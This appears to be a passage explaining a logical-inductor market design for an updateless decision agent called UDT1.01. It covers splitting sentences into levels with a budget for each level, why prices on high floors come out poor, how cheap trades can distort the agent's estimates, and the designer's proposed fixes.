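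This rule separates easy facts from hard ones without anyone having to list them. If the string is 0 at even positions and 1 at odd ones, the program can immediately compute the bit at position 206,892,346, and the agent refuses to pay. The agent still pays when the question is about a distant digit of π. Where the rule separates easy from hard depends on how Omega phrases the question. If Omega writes a billion as 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, the question is so long that the program has time to calculate the digit.

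A market that works this way has to let traders bet on infinitely many sentences. LIA can't allow that, because Budgeter would have to add up infinitely many possible losses and MarketMaker would have to find infinitely many prices at once. The proposed solution arranges the sentences like rooms in an infinitely tall hotel, with all sentences of length n on floor n. A trader takes money from a bank on the ground floor. On each floor it bets some of the money, leaves some for the next day, and takes the rest up to the next floor.

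One proposal divides sentences into ordered levels, each containing finitely many sentences. A trader's bet on a sentence may depend only on prices at the same level or lower, from that day or earlier, so the market can calculate prices one level at a time. Each trader has a separate budget for each level and can't exceed it, so the market never has to add up losses across all levels. If someone asks about a long sentence years later, the market can calculate what its price would have been.

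This fills the gaps in LIA's early prices, but the prices on high floors may still be bad. A trader that starts with a dollar and leaves half of its remaining money on each floor has about a tenth of a cent for floor 10 and a ten-thousandth of a cent for floor 20. Another trader can carry a whole dollar straight to floor 20 and set the prices there almost as it likes. Any trader that doesn't risk losing its money on ever higher floors can be outbid above some height. The prices now depend on how each trader divides its money among floors, as well as on each trader's weight.

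A trader could correct prices on very high floors, but it would wait a long time to get its money back. For example, suppose a trader that goes up to floor 2^m on day m gets its money back on day 2^m. If it starts on day 2, it can next trade on days 4, 16 and 65,536. UDT1.01's designer is confident that for any constant c, sentences of length up to c × n eventually have good prices on day n, but gives no proof. For much longer sentences, a trader can keep the prices sensible only on rare days.

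The hotel's ban on looking at higher floors also weakens some of the usual guarantees. In an ordinary logical inductor, a trader can compare today's estimate of a policy's value with the market's expectation of its later estimate, and bet on the difference. The ban prevents this bet when the sentence about the later estimate is longer. Demski's method of policy selection relies on the early market expecting good results from later prices, so it might not work as well here.

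Cheap trades cause another difficulty. UDT1.01 uses the market's estimates of how much an action in one situation affects the agent's overall prospects. If nobody bets against them, traders can push these estimates far from the truth with fractions of a cent, and the agent may then permanently commit to a terrible decision. The designer suggests making traders bid for influence at an auction, so that they would have to put up real money to exaggerate it, but hasn't worked out how to do this.

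Early beliefs about very distant questions will probably be poor under any such scheme, so the designer also wants an early self's influence over distant decisions to shrink quickly. An agent making a decision in the far future would then ignore its earliest selves and consult a more recent one, whose prices reflect more traders and more proofs.
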